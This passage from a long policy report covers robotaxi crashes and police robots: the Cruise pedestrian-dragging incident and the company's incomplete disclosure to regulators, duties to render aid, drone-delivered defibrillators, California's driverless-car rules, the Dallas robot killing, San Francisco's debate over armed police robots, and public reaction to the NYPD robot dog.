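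Pulling over makes sense when the main danger is other traffic, but it is safe only if the space around and under the car is empty, which is uncertain just after a collision. The lidar had a poor view of the area close to the bumper. One side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify them as part of a person. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have been aware of the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

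As the car dragged the woman, her body resisted its motion, and at 3.8 seconds the left front wheel began to spin. Two seconds later, the software treated the wheel slip as a fault and brought the car gradually to a stop. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car should have waited for a remote worker's confirmation before moving, or had a safety driver aboard. Either would probably have prevented the dragging.

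Waiting after a collision delays traffic and risks a second crash, but on a city street these harms are small. Suppose that robotaxis stop in a lane after 1,000 collisions, and that one of these leaves a person under the car (the figures are invented). If every car waits 30 seconds for a remote worker to look, lanes are blocked for a little over eight hours in total, with some risk of a second crash. If every car pulls over immediately, one person is dragged. On a motorway at 70 mph the risk of a second crash is much higher, and moving might be better after a scrape with another car. A sensible rule would therefore depend on what the car has hit. The Cruise car got this wrong, so a car that is uncertain what it has hit should stay where it is.

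Koopman suspects that public pressure influenced the design. Cruise's cars had repeatedly stopped in San Francisco's streets, blocking traffic and getting in the way of fire crews, so the company had good reason to want them out of the lane quickly.

### The call that a bystander made

A bystander called 911 at 9.31 p.m., two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called, although the remote staff had seen the woman on the car's bonnet. If one of them had called half a minute after the impact, the emergency services would have known about her about 90 seconds sooner. An automatic crash call like Europe's might not have gone out, because hitting a pedestrian at that speed often does not set off an airbag.

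Emergency crews arrived at 9.37 and successfully used the car's intercom to ask the remote staff to keep it still while they freed her. Information spread much more slowly within the company. Cruise's incident team in San Francisco labelled the crash a minor collision at 9.49 and did not upgrade it to a major one with an injury until 11.31. The first message in the team's chat that clearly described the dragging came at 3.45 the next morning, more than six hours after contractors in Arizona watched it happen.

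### What Cruise told regulators

On 3 October, Cruise showed San Francisco officials the full video and discussed the dragging with them. It also met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. The DMV says Cruise did not disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel says this was because a poor internet connection disrupted the video and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Journalists saw a version that ended at the moment of impact.

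Cruise also had to file written reports with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging. A paralegal drafted the first with little oversight, but Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director both approved a draft that didn't mention the dragging. By the time of the meetings, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about it, including the chief executive.

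According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had not intended to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. A bad connection can explain an omission in one meeting, but not in a written report eight days later, when there was plenty of time to add a sentence.

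The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the failure to disclose, as Cruise acknowledged. Cruise then recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it cut its workforce by 24 per cent. In 2024, California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000. It had also reportedly settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million.

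The three fines total about $2.1 million, which is little compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing the permits hurt Cruise more because it stopped the cars. A company deciding whether to tell a regulator bad news therefore has more reason to fear losing its permit than being fined.

### Who must help whom

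Drivers have the clearest duty to help the injured. Section 20003 of California's Vehicle Code requires a driver involved in an injury crash to give reasonable assistance, including arranging transport to a doctor or hospital if an injured person plainly needs treatment or asks for it. The duty does not depend on who was at fault. The Nissan's driver fled, which is a crime even if the pedestrian should not have been crossing.

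Strangers in the United States generally have no duty to help an injured person, though a few states, including Vermont and Minnesota, require some help in an emergency. Germany and France punish anyone who withholds help they could safely give.

Police officers have less of a duty to rescue people than most people probably expect. *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) concerned Joshua DeShaney, a four-year-old whose father beat him until he had permanent brain damage. County social workers had received repeated reports of abuse but left him in the home. The US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process restrains the state from harming people but does not oblige it to protect them from one another. Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to police who fail to rescue someone.

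The state's duty changes once it takes control of a person. In *City of Revere v. Massachusetts General Hospital* (1983), police shot a man as he fled a suspected burglary and had him taken to hospital, which then sought payment from the city. The court left the question of who pays to state law but held that due process requires the government to provide medical care to people injured while police are apprehending them. *DeShaney* explains that this duty arises because a person in custody can no longer go and get help.

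An officer who fails in this duty can go to prison. In 2022, a federal jury convicted three former Minneapolis officers of violating George Floyd's rights by failing to give him medical aid while Derek Chauvin knelt on his neck. States have added their own duties, and California requires every police force to have a policy that officers must promptly provide or summon medical help for people hurt by force, when it is reasonable and safe.

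An injured driver whom an officer finds on a motorway therefore has a weaker constitutional claim to help than a suspect whom the officer has shot. Nearly every officer would help both, because department policy, training and decency require it. The difference matters mainly if nobody helped and the family sues.

### A driver's duty in a car without a driver

A machine can perform two parts of the driver's duty fairly well, staying at the scene and identifying the vehicle. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a driverless car to be able to display or transfer its owner's or operator's details after a crash. The duty to give assistance is harder to adapt to driverless cars, and state legislatures have tried different solutions.

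Texas's 2017 law on automated vehicles requires "the automated motor vehicle or any human operator" to comply after an accident with the same chapter of the traffic code as other drivers, including its duty to give reasonable assistance to the injured. A court can't punish a car, so in practice the responsibility has to fall on a company. The same law treated the owner of the driving system as the operator for the purposes of traffic law.

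Also in 2017, North Carolina replaced the duty with a list of steps that a driverless car and its operator can take. The law treats the driver's duties as satisfied if the vehicle or its operator promptly reports the crash to the police, "calls for medical assistance, if appropriate", and keeps the vehicle at the scene until an officer releases it.

North Carolina's version requires less but is much easier to enforce, because telephone records show whether anyone called an ambulance, while whether a remote worker gave "reasonable assistance" is open to dispute. Cruise would have failed North Carolina's test, since its staff apparently called nobody. But the words "if appropriate" leave the decision to the company, which may have classed a serious crash as minor, as Cruise did. A stricter law could require a call whenever the car may have hit a person.

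Neither version covers the harm that Cruise's car did by moving an injured person. First-aiders learn not to do this without good reason, but a car can do so before anyone has time to call for help. A legislature could also require the car to stay completely still after a possible impact with a person until someone has checked.

### A police robot or drone that finds someone hurt

Police officers keep their duties when they work through a machine. If a police robot injures somebody during an arrest, *City of Revere* should require the city to provide medical care, just as it would if an officer had shot the person, even if no officer was with the robot.

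If a patrol robot or drone merely comes across an injured person, the federal Constitution would probably not require its operator to do anything under *DeShaney*. But state law or the police force's own policy may well require a response. A force that has told its officers to call an ambulance for anyone they find injured would have trouble explaining why a drone pilot need not do the same.

The police face more legal risk when they make a person's situation worse. Most federal appeals courts accept some version of a *state-created danger* rule, under which officials can be liable for putting a person in greater danger, although the conditions are strict. Suppose a passer-by reports a man lying beside a road, and a drone pilot sees him, takes him for a sleeping drunk and cancels the ambulance. The man has a head injury and dies. If the drone had never flown, the ambulance would have come.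 His family would have a better argument than if the police had only been slow, but they might still lose, because courts usually require something much worse than an honest mistake.

A robot can also create danger by appearing to offer help, as the K5 in Huntington Park did with its unconnected emergency button. A simple policy would cover most of these cases by requiring whoever is watching the robot's video to call an ambulance for anyone who seems hurt, and forbidding them to cancel one based on the video alone.

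### Defibrillators by drone

The best evidence on whether a machine can do more than summon help comes from drones that carry automated external defibrillators. A defibrillator of this kind gives an untrained person spoken instructions for delivering an electric shock to someone whose heart has stopped pumping. For the most treatable kind of cardiac arrest, the success of a shock falls by about 10 per cent with each minute of delay, according to *Application of Technology in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation, a Narrative Review*.

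In September 2024, researchers from the University of Warwick and the Welsh ambulance service simulated drone deliveries of defibrillators at a disused airfield (Smith, Powell and colleagues, 2025, *The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response*). A volunteer found a dummy that was not breathing, called 999 and began chest compressions. The drone flew itself to the scene while a remote pilot stood ready to intervene. It then hovered 10 metres up and lowered the defibrillator on a winch. The call handler told the volunteer when it was safe to fetch the defibrillator.

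| Stage | Median time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
| Emergency call to take-off | 2:18 |
| Flight of about 1.2 km | 2:19 |
| Emergency call to drone's arrival | 4:43 |
| Drone's arrival to safe approach | 1:47 |
| Drone's arrival to first shock | 4:35 |
| Emergency call to first shock | 9:13 |

(The stages don't add up exactly, because they are medians and not every simulation reached a shock.)

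The flight took only a quarter of the total time, and half of the total time passed after the drone had arrived. A slow winch took up part of that half, which a better design could fix. The volunteers spent most of the rest opening an unfamiliar case and attaching the pads, while the call handler and the defibrillator's recorded voice sometimes gave conflicting instructions. They were away from the dummy for only 16 seconds, but they stopped compressions for two and a half minutes in all. A case that opens easily and a call handler who knows the device would help more than a faster drone.

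Reliability was also a problem. Of 22 planned simulations, bad weather stopped ten and a technical fault stopped another. In two of the remaining 11, the drone lost its connection intermittently and turned back without delivering anything, and in two more the volunteer failed to give a shock. Volunteers gave a shock in the other seven. The flights took place on an open airfield with no trees, wires or traffic.

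In real emergencies in Sweden, the number of cases in which a drone could help also fell at each stage. Sofia Schierbeck and colleagues (2023), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, followed 211 alerts for suspected cardiac arrest between April 2021 and May 2022. Drones took off for 72 of them and delivered 58 defibrillators. In 37 cases the drone arrived before the ambulance, by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds. Only 18 of those 37 patients were in cardiac arrest. Bystanders attached the defibrillator to six of them, two received a shock, and one of the two was alive 30 days later.

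The flights are worthwhile even with one survivor from 211 alerts, because an unnecessary flight costs little and a three-minute lead over the ambulance is useful. The main weakness was the same as with the Welsh dummy. For 12 of the 18 patients in cardiac arrest, a defibrillator arrived before the ambulance but nobody attached it. Some bystanders may have been alone and reluctant to stop compressions, and others may have seen the ambulance coming.

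### What this would mean at a crash

A defibrillator does not help most people hurt in a crash. When an injured driver's heart stops, the cause is usually blood loss, a blocked airway or a crushed chest, and a shock treats none of these. The main exception is a driver who crashed because their heart had stopped.

A drone could bring a tourniquet or dressings instead, but a bystander would then have to find the wound and apply the tourniquet tightly enough, which is harder than following a defibrillator's spoken instructions. Delivery would also be harder on a road. The Warwick team kept its drone 20 metres to one side of the volunteer for safety, which is more than the width of five motorway lanes. On a motorway, the drone would therefore have to lower its load onto the verge or wait until someone had stopped the traffic.

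Drones already carry blood to hospitals in Rwanda, though not to the roadside. Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues (2022) found that drone deliveries took about 50 minutes on average, well over an hour less than the estimated time by road, and that hospitals threw away less expired blood. The drones help because trained staff are there to use the blood. At a crash, a drone could similarly bring blood to a paramedic already treating the driver, which is more promising than asking a bystander to improvise.

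### When emergency crews meet a driverless car

Most driverless cars that come near an injured person will be passing a crash they were not involved in, and they can help most by keeping out of the way. California adopted new rules on this on 28 April 2026. The parts on emergency response took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

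Companies must now staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency crews whenever their cars are on the road, and answer within 30 seconds. Each car needs a two-way voice link that reaches a remote worker within the same time. That worker must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let the crew move it, or move it as the crew directs. Emergency officials can send a *geofencing* message, an electronic order that closes an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that police can now issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation.

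The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction to its cars, so the cars may take longer to leave. A robotaxi at 25 mph covers more than 0.8 miles in two minutes and could easily drive into the area before the instruction reaches it. Crews at a new crash will still need to stop cars by hand. Inside Global Tech, a law blog, notes that the voice link requirement may conflict with federal law, because NHTSA regulates vehicle design.

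On 2 October 2023, the crew spoke quickly with remote staff, which these rules would have guaranteed. The rules would not have stopped the dragging, which was over in nine seconds. They would have helped more in the months before, when firefighters were struggling with Cruise cars that had stopped in their way.

The DMV also gained the power to restrict a permit immediately, without suspending it, if a company's cars pose an imminent hazard. It used this power within months, barring the driverless cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from California's freeways on 11 November 2026. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

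The DMV cited two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day on Interstate 280, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a *traffic break*, in which police hold back the traffic behind them to keep the road ahead clear. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the Burlingame incident and there was no collision.

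Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over similar problems and resumed them gradually from late July. According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles Cruise's failure, since in both cases the software put the car somewhere worse by avoiding a familiar danger, such as traffic from behind.

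Waymo's general safety record is strong. By the company's count, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes across 270 million driverless miles to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had, and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and cars keep changing, so old miles are limited evidence about the current version. The injury count also leaves out near misses, such as a car driving through a closure and forcing the road crew to jump clear, so a company could have an excellent crash record and still endanger people working at a crash scene.

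The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. It has set no date for a decision. More miles without a crash would be weak proof, so Waymo could instead invite the highway patrol to stage traffic breaks and lane closures on a closed road, at night and in rain, and publish how many its cars got wrong.

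## Robots that use force, from Dallas to San Francisco

On 7 July 2016, during a protest in Dallas against police brutality, an army reservist named Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers. Other officers cornered him in a college building. After negotiations failed, they killed him with an explosive carried by a remotely operated robot, the first time an American police force had used a robot to kill someone.

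People made all the decisions. Police commanders agreed to use the robot, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper*. The police chief, David Brown, took responsibility for the decision, the Texas radio station KFYO reported. An officer controlled the robot, a bomb-disposal machine, so the case shows what police may do from a distance but not what a machine may decide alone.

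A grand jury declined to charge the officers on 31 January 2018. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* explains that every police shooting in Dallas had to go before a grand jury, so the referral did not mean that prosecutors suspected a crime. A grand jury meets in secret, decides only whether to bring criminal charges and gives no reasons. Its decision therefore sets no precedent on whether the killing was constitutional.

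The public record is also limited. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reported that the authorities had withheld the ballistic reports and the negotiation transcripts. The transcripts matter most because the case for killing Johnson depends on how likely he was to shoot again and whether further negotiation might have worked.

### The American test for force

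The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and courts treat shooting or restraining a suspect as a seizure. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) concerned a Memphis officer who shot an unarmed 15-year-old climbing a fence to escape after a burglary. The Supreme Court held that police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if they have good reason to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. They must also give a warning where feasible.

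*Graham v. Connor* (1989) set the general test. A court asks whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without hindsight. It considers how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether the suspect was resisting or fleeing. It also takes into account that officers often have to make split-second decisions.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) began in April 2016, when officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway outside Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired two shots into the car, though he could not see inside. Barnes was dead by the time other officers arrived. The lower courts found the shooting lawful after considering only the two seconds before the first shot, when Felix was clinging to a moving car.

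The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach, holding that courts must consider all the relevant circumstances, including the reason for the stop and what each person did beforehand. The justices did not decide whether the shooting was reasonable, or whether an officer's own role in creating the danger counts against him. Felix arguably created the danger by jumping onto the car.

This longer view matters more when police use a robot against a cornered suspect than in most shootings, because they have usually had time to talk, wait and plan. The allowance for split-second decisions should therefore carry less weight, and a court can now ask what happened during that time. The question that the Court left open also matters, because a robot that enters a room may provoke the attack that police then use to justify force.

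### A machine with no life to defend

Officers who shoot someone commonly say that they feared for their lives. A robot's operator usually cannot say this, because the operator is well out of range. The law also does not let police kill someone to save equipment such as a robot. Governing, a magazine for state and local officials, notes that a robot need not fear for its life, which raises the question of when it should use force at all.

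*Garner* also allows police to use deadly force against someone who seriously threatens other people. A gunman firing from a window endangers everyone in the street, even if the robot's operator is somewhere safe. San Francisco's police relied on this argument in 2022, when they asked for permission to use robots this way to prevent further loss of life.

The reply is sound, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. Suppose an armed man is alone in an empty building and officers have cover at every exit. He would endanger any officers who went in, but with a robot available nobody has to, and the police can wait, even if it takes all night. If he is holding hostages, they may die while the police wait, but an explosive could kill them too. The argument for lethal force by robot is strongest when a gunman is still able to shoot people, no bystander is near him, and the police have no safer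 way to stop him. Dallas may have been such a case, which is why the missing transcripts are important.

The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* argues that robots make lethal force more likely because they let officers kill impersonally, from a distance. The opposite is also plausible, since an operator in no danger has less reason to panic. Lethal uses are too rare for anyone to have measured which effect is larger.

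### Necessity and proportionality

The United Nations' *Basic Principles* are stricter than the American test. An American court asks whether a reasonable officer could have chosen the force used, and the Constitution does not generally require the least harmful option. The *Basic Principles* do require it, because their requirement of *necessity* rules out shooting when something less extreme would be enough. Their requirement of *proportionality* rules out even necessary force if the harm is out of scale with the threat.

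The *Basic Principles* were written with firearms in mind, but it would make little sense to hold explosives to a lower standard. Under the firearms standard, having a robot can make lethal force harder to justify, because the police would have to explain why it wasn't enough to use the robot to carry a telephone to the suspect or show negotiators what was happening in the room.

European human rights law also examines how an operation was planned. *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) concerned three IRA members whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar, believing that the three were about to detonate a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but found that the authorities had violated the right to life in how they planned and controlled the operation. The same reasoning would suit cases involving robots well, because the commander's decision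 to send a robot usually matters more than how the operator steers it.

### San Francisco's vote and reversal

In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors, the city's elected legislators, had to consider whether police robots could use force, because a new state law, AB 481, required them to approve a policy for the police's existing robots. Until then, the city had neither allowed nor forbidden robots to use force. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee handling the draft policy, added a sentence that banned robots from using force against anyone. The police struck it out, according to Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site. Their replacement allowed robots to use deadly force when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and outweighed "any other force option available".

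The board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November. *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said that the police department had no armed robots and no plans to fit any with guns. In extreme circumstances, however, a robot could carry an explosive charge to breach a building or to incapacitate or disorient a dangerous person. Only the chief or one of two senior deputies could authorise this.

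The police classed such a charge as an intermediate use of force, or as a higher category if it seriously injured or killed someone. Because the category depended partly on the result, it was little help to a commander deciding whether to use the charge. Using a charge that may kill the person it is meant to disorient should require the same justification as firing a gun at them.

After a week of protests, the supervisors voted unanimously on 6 December to ban the use of robots for deadly force, as Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022) reported. Supervisor Gordon Mar had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). The board also sent the question back to a committee, which could have led it to allow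 narrower uses later.

San Francisco's ban on deadly force by robots is still in place four years later. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, in effect since 22 January 2023, states that "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The policy does not forbid using robots for less-lethal force, and it lists "criminal apprehensions" among their permitted uses. The ban applies only to the ground robots in that policy, because drones have a separate policy.

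The police do not seem to have needed the power they lost. In 2025 they used small throwable robots seven times to find suspects during searches and other high-risk operations, and nobody was hurt, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). They used the larger robots only for training. One year is weak evidence about an emergency as rare as the one in Dallas, but it does show that officers ordinarily use the robots to look into rooms.

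### Bans, exemptions and pending bills

Most American police forces have no specific law against arming a ground robot, as Guariglia (2026) rightly says in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. But Guariglia's broader claim that no laws protect Americans from armed police drones and robots goes too far, because some laws restrict armed drones. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, and Virginia forbids its police to use armed drones. A 2018 federal law forbids anyone to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission.

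Most of the newer proposals cover both. The table shows how each rule would treat force by police against a person.

| Rule | Machines covered | Lethal force | Less-lethal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco policy | Ground robots | Banned | Not banned | In force since 2023 |
| North Dakota law | Drones | Banned | Not banned | Passed in 2015 |
| California AB 2681 | Both | Banned | Banned | Vetoed in 2024 |
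| Massachusetts H.5444 | Both | Banned | Banned | Passed by the House in May 2026 |
| New York City Introduction 871 | Robots | Banned | Banned | In committee |
| New York State S 3049 | Robots | Banned | Banned | In committee |
| New York State Responsible Robotics Act | Both | Police exempt | Police exempt | Proposed |

Less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas and rubber bullets, are the main point of disagreement. California's legislature passed its ban with no votes against it, but the governor vetoed it. In *AB 2681 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) supported the bill's aim but objected that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects out of a building with less-lethal force. That is a reasonable use, since the alternative may be officers with guns at the door. But police may use such force more often once it takes so little effort, and "less-lethal" weapons do sometimes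 kill. A legislature could allow robots to use such force only against armed, barricaded suspects and require a public report each time.

Massachusetts has gone furthest towards a general ban. The House passed its bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to House speaker Ron Mariano's notice, *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), by the law firm Mintz, describes an exemption for police in emergencies with an imminent threat. The exemption in the text of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* is narrower. It would let police use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, and to destroy property, such as by breaking down a door, when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. It would not let them aim the robot at a person. The bill still needed the Senate's approval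 in July, shortly before the formal session ended, and does not appear to have become law.

New York City has been slower. Human Rights Watch's *Don’t Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) praised a March 2021 city bill against armed police robots as a model for other places. Five years later, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026) lists a very similar bill as newly introduced and in committee. LegiList's *S 3049* (2025) describes a state bill that would also ban surveillance by police robots, which probably makes it much harder to pass. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a rival state bill that exempts the police.

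### Axon's Taser drone and the makers' promises

Where no law settles the question, manufacturers help decide whether police robots are armed. In June 2022, days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company Axon announced a drone armed with a Taser, its weapon that incapacitates people with an electric shock. Axon wanted to install the drones in schools and other likely targets before any attack, with live video cameras to help the operator find a gunman.

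According to Government Fleet, software would have helped to aim the drone, but a human operator who had accepted "legal and moral responsibility" would have made every decision to use force. Responsibility would be less clear if the software aimed badly and the drone shocked a fleeing pupil. The operator would have chosen to fire, but would not have written the software and might have had only a second or two to check its aim. The company should remain responsible for its part, even if the operator has promised to take responsibility.

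Axon had an ethics board to advise it on such products. Fortune (2022) reported that the board had voted against the drone a week before Rick Smith, the chief executive, decided to go ahead. Nine members, a majority, resigned on 6 June. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) objected to the surveillance as well as the weapon. EFF pointed out that a person might not hear or understand a drone's commands, and would then receive a shock for failing to obey.

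*Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) reports that Axon halted the project the same day. The board could not stop the drone by voting, but its members could embarrass the company by resigning, which they could do only once. Axon continued to pursue drones and bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). By April 2025 it was offering American police a small drone and ground robot for searching buildings (DRONELIFE, 2025).

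In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other companies, including the Chinese robot maker Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. The pledge binds only the companies that signed it, and they can withdraw at any time. It also cannot stop buyers from adding weapons, and Mintz notes that people have mounted machine guns on robot dogs. The Robot Report noted that Boston Dynamics helped draft the Massachusetts bill, which suggests that the company accepts this limit.

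Montgomery County's police fly Skydio drones to emergency calls. In 2026 Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to suggest it would prevent the military from arming its drones. EFF concludes that Skydio will not restrict any customer. Bry's answer was about the military, so EFF's conclusion goes further than he did, but it is a fair warning to a city that relies on a supplier's principles, which can change, instead of its own rules.

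Another company, Campus Guardian Angel, has revived the idea of armed drones in schools. EFF reports that the company planned pilot programs in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026, with drones that can distract an attacker, crash into them or fire an irritant. The demonstrations EFF saw used stationary mannequins, which are much easier to hit than a gunman in a corridor full of running children.

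### A robot that holds a stopped car

The GoBetween, a 2019 prototype, uses a mild form of force in traffic stops, the most common kind of police stop. Government Fleet's *Could a Robot Make Traffic Stops Safer?* (2019) describes a robot on a long rod that extends from the front of the patrol car to the driver's window. The officer and driver talk through a screen and camera, and a small printer issues the ticket. During the stop, the robot places a spike strip in front of the car's rear wheels, which would puncture the tyres if the driver drove off. The robot carries no weapons, and no police force seems to have adopted it.

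Its inventor wanted to make stops safer. In *Barnes v. Felix*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately, joined by three colleagues, to stress how dangerous stops can be for officers. Drivers rarely kill officers, though. In 2019, the law professor Jordan Blair Woods estimated from Florida records that it happens in about one of every 6.5 million routine stops. A robot could also protect drivers. If Felix had stayed in his patrol car, he could not have jumped onto the doorsill and would have had much less reason to shoot.

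The spike strip is probably a use of force, at least once someone drives over it. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police blocked a road with a lorry, and a fleeing driver crashed into it and died. The Supreme Court held that this was a seizure, because the police stopped him by a means they had deliberately put in place. Stopping a car with a spike strip fits that description. Before anyone drives over it, the strip restrains the driver without touching them, more like a locked door. The driver of a stopped car is already not free to leave, so a court would mainly ask whether this way of enforcing the stop was reasonable.

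Using the strip is hard to justify for most drivers. *Graham* requires attention to the facts of each case, but the GoBetween places the strip automatically, whether the driver has a broken tail light or a warrant for murder. The strip could also endanger drivers, since one on a motorway shoulder may need to move out of the way of a drifting lorry, and one who panics and drives off on punctured tyres may lose control. An officer should therefore have to decide whether to use the strip and warn the driver that it is there, and should be able to withdraw it instantly.

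The Massachusetts bill might ban the device altogether. It would criminalize using a robot to physically restrain a person, even for someone acting with official authority, and the police exemption covers only armed robots used for the listed purposes. A defence lawyer could argue that the strip restrains the car and that the driver can still get out and walk. The legislature should settle this in the text, since an officer could otherwise face up to two and a half years in jail for using equipment the department supplied.

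Someone unlawfully injured by the strip could sue the officer who used it, but under *qualified immunity*, American officials do not have to pay damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. A new kind of robot may have no earlier case, so the first people it injures could lose even if a court finds that the police violated their rights. Cities do not have this immunity, but they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. A department that places a strip at every stop has such a policy, which would make the city easier to sue than the officer. The manufacturer might also be liable if the strip failed to retract.

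### Following a driver instead of chasing

According to Kavanaugh, when a driver flees a stop, the officer can let the driver go and try to find them later, give chase, shoot at the tyres, or grab hold of the car, and every option is dangerous. Kavanaugh cited a newspaper investigation that counted more than 500 bystanders killed in police chases from 2017 to 2022, or about one every four days.

A drone gives police another choice, because patrol cars can drop back while a pilot keeps the fleeing car in view. The driver may slow down once the sirens stop, and officers can make the arrest when the car is parked. The Policing Project's model policy, *Police Robots*, lists helping in pursuits among the current uses of police robots. It is much less clear how often drones replace chases rather than join them.

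Speed is the main limitation. Montgomery County's older drones flew at up to about 35 mph, so a car doing 70 would be more than half a mile ahead after one minute. A zoom lens helps on a straight road but not among buildings. The method therefore suits town streets with traffic better than motorways. Kavanaugh also worried that more drivers would flee if they knew police would not chase them, and a drone would ease that worry only if it could usually keep up.

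Following a car with a camera drone is not a use of force unless the drone physically coerces someone, for example by ramming the car or dropping something in its path. Police have little constitutional reason to use a drone instead of chasing the car. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed an officer to end a chase by ramming the car, which left the driver paralysed. In *County of Sacramento v. Lewis* (1998), it held that someone hurt in a chase generally has no due process claim unless the police meant to cause harm. State law and each department's pursuit policy therefore matter more than the Fourth Amendment in deciding whether police chase a car.

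Officers may still use force because of what the drone's pilot tells them. For example, a pilot might lose a silver car behind a building, pick up a different silver car on the other side and direct officers to it, and the officers might then stop an innocent family at gunpoint. A court would judge the officers by what they reasonably believed, and they had good reason to trust the pilot, who never touched anyone. The department can reduce this risk by requiring pilots to say at once when they lose sight of a car and requiring officers to check the number plate before they draw their guns.

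## Whether the public trusts and obeys police robots

In 2022, protesters in San Francisco objected to robots that could kill. New York's robot dog was unarmed, but protests still ended its first trial in 2021. The police brought it back two years later. There is now some evidence on whether people approve of police machines and obey them, but most of it comes from drones, cameras and experiments rather than police robots on the street.

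### New York's robot dog

Digidog is the New York police's name for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The city leased one in 2020, and police used it at scenes in the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, according to Snopes' *Does the NYPD Use Robot Dogs in Its Police Work?* Boston Dynamics says the robot's camera let officers confirm from a safe distance that the suspects in a Bronx home invasion had fled.

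Critics called the robot creepy and dystopian. They also asked whether it was a surveillance drone, why the city was paying for it when budgets were tight, and how it fitted with police reform. The police replied that it kept officers out of danger and cost less than their existing robots, but this did not settle the question about surveillance. Police Magazine reported that the force cut short a trial planned to last until August 2021 and that the city would end the $94,200 contract.

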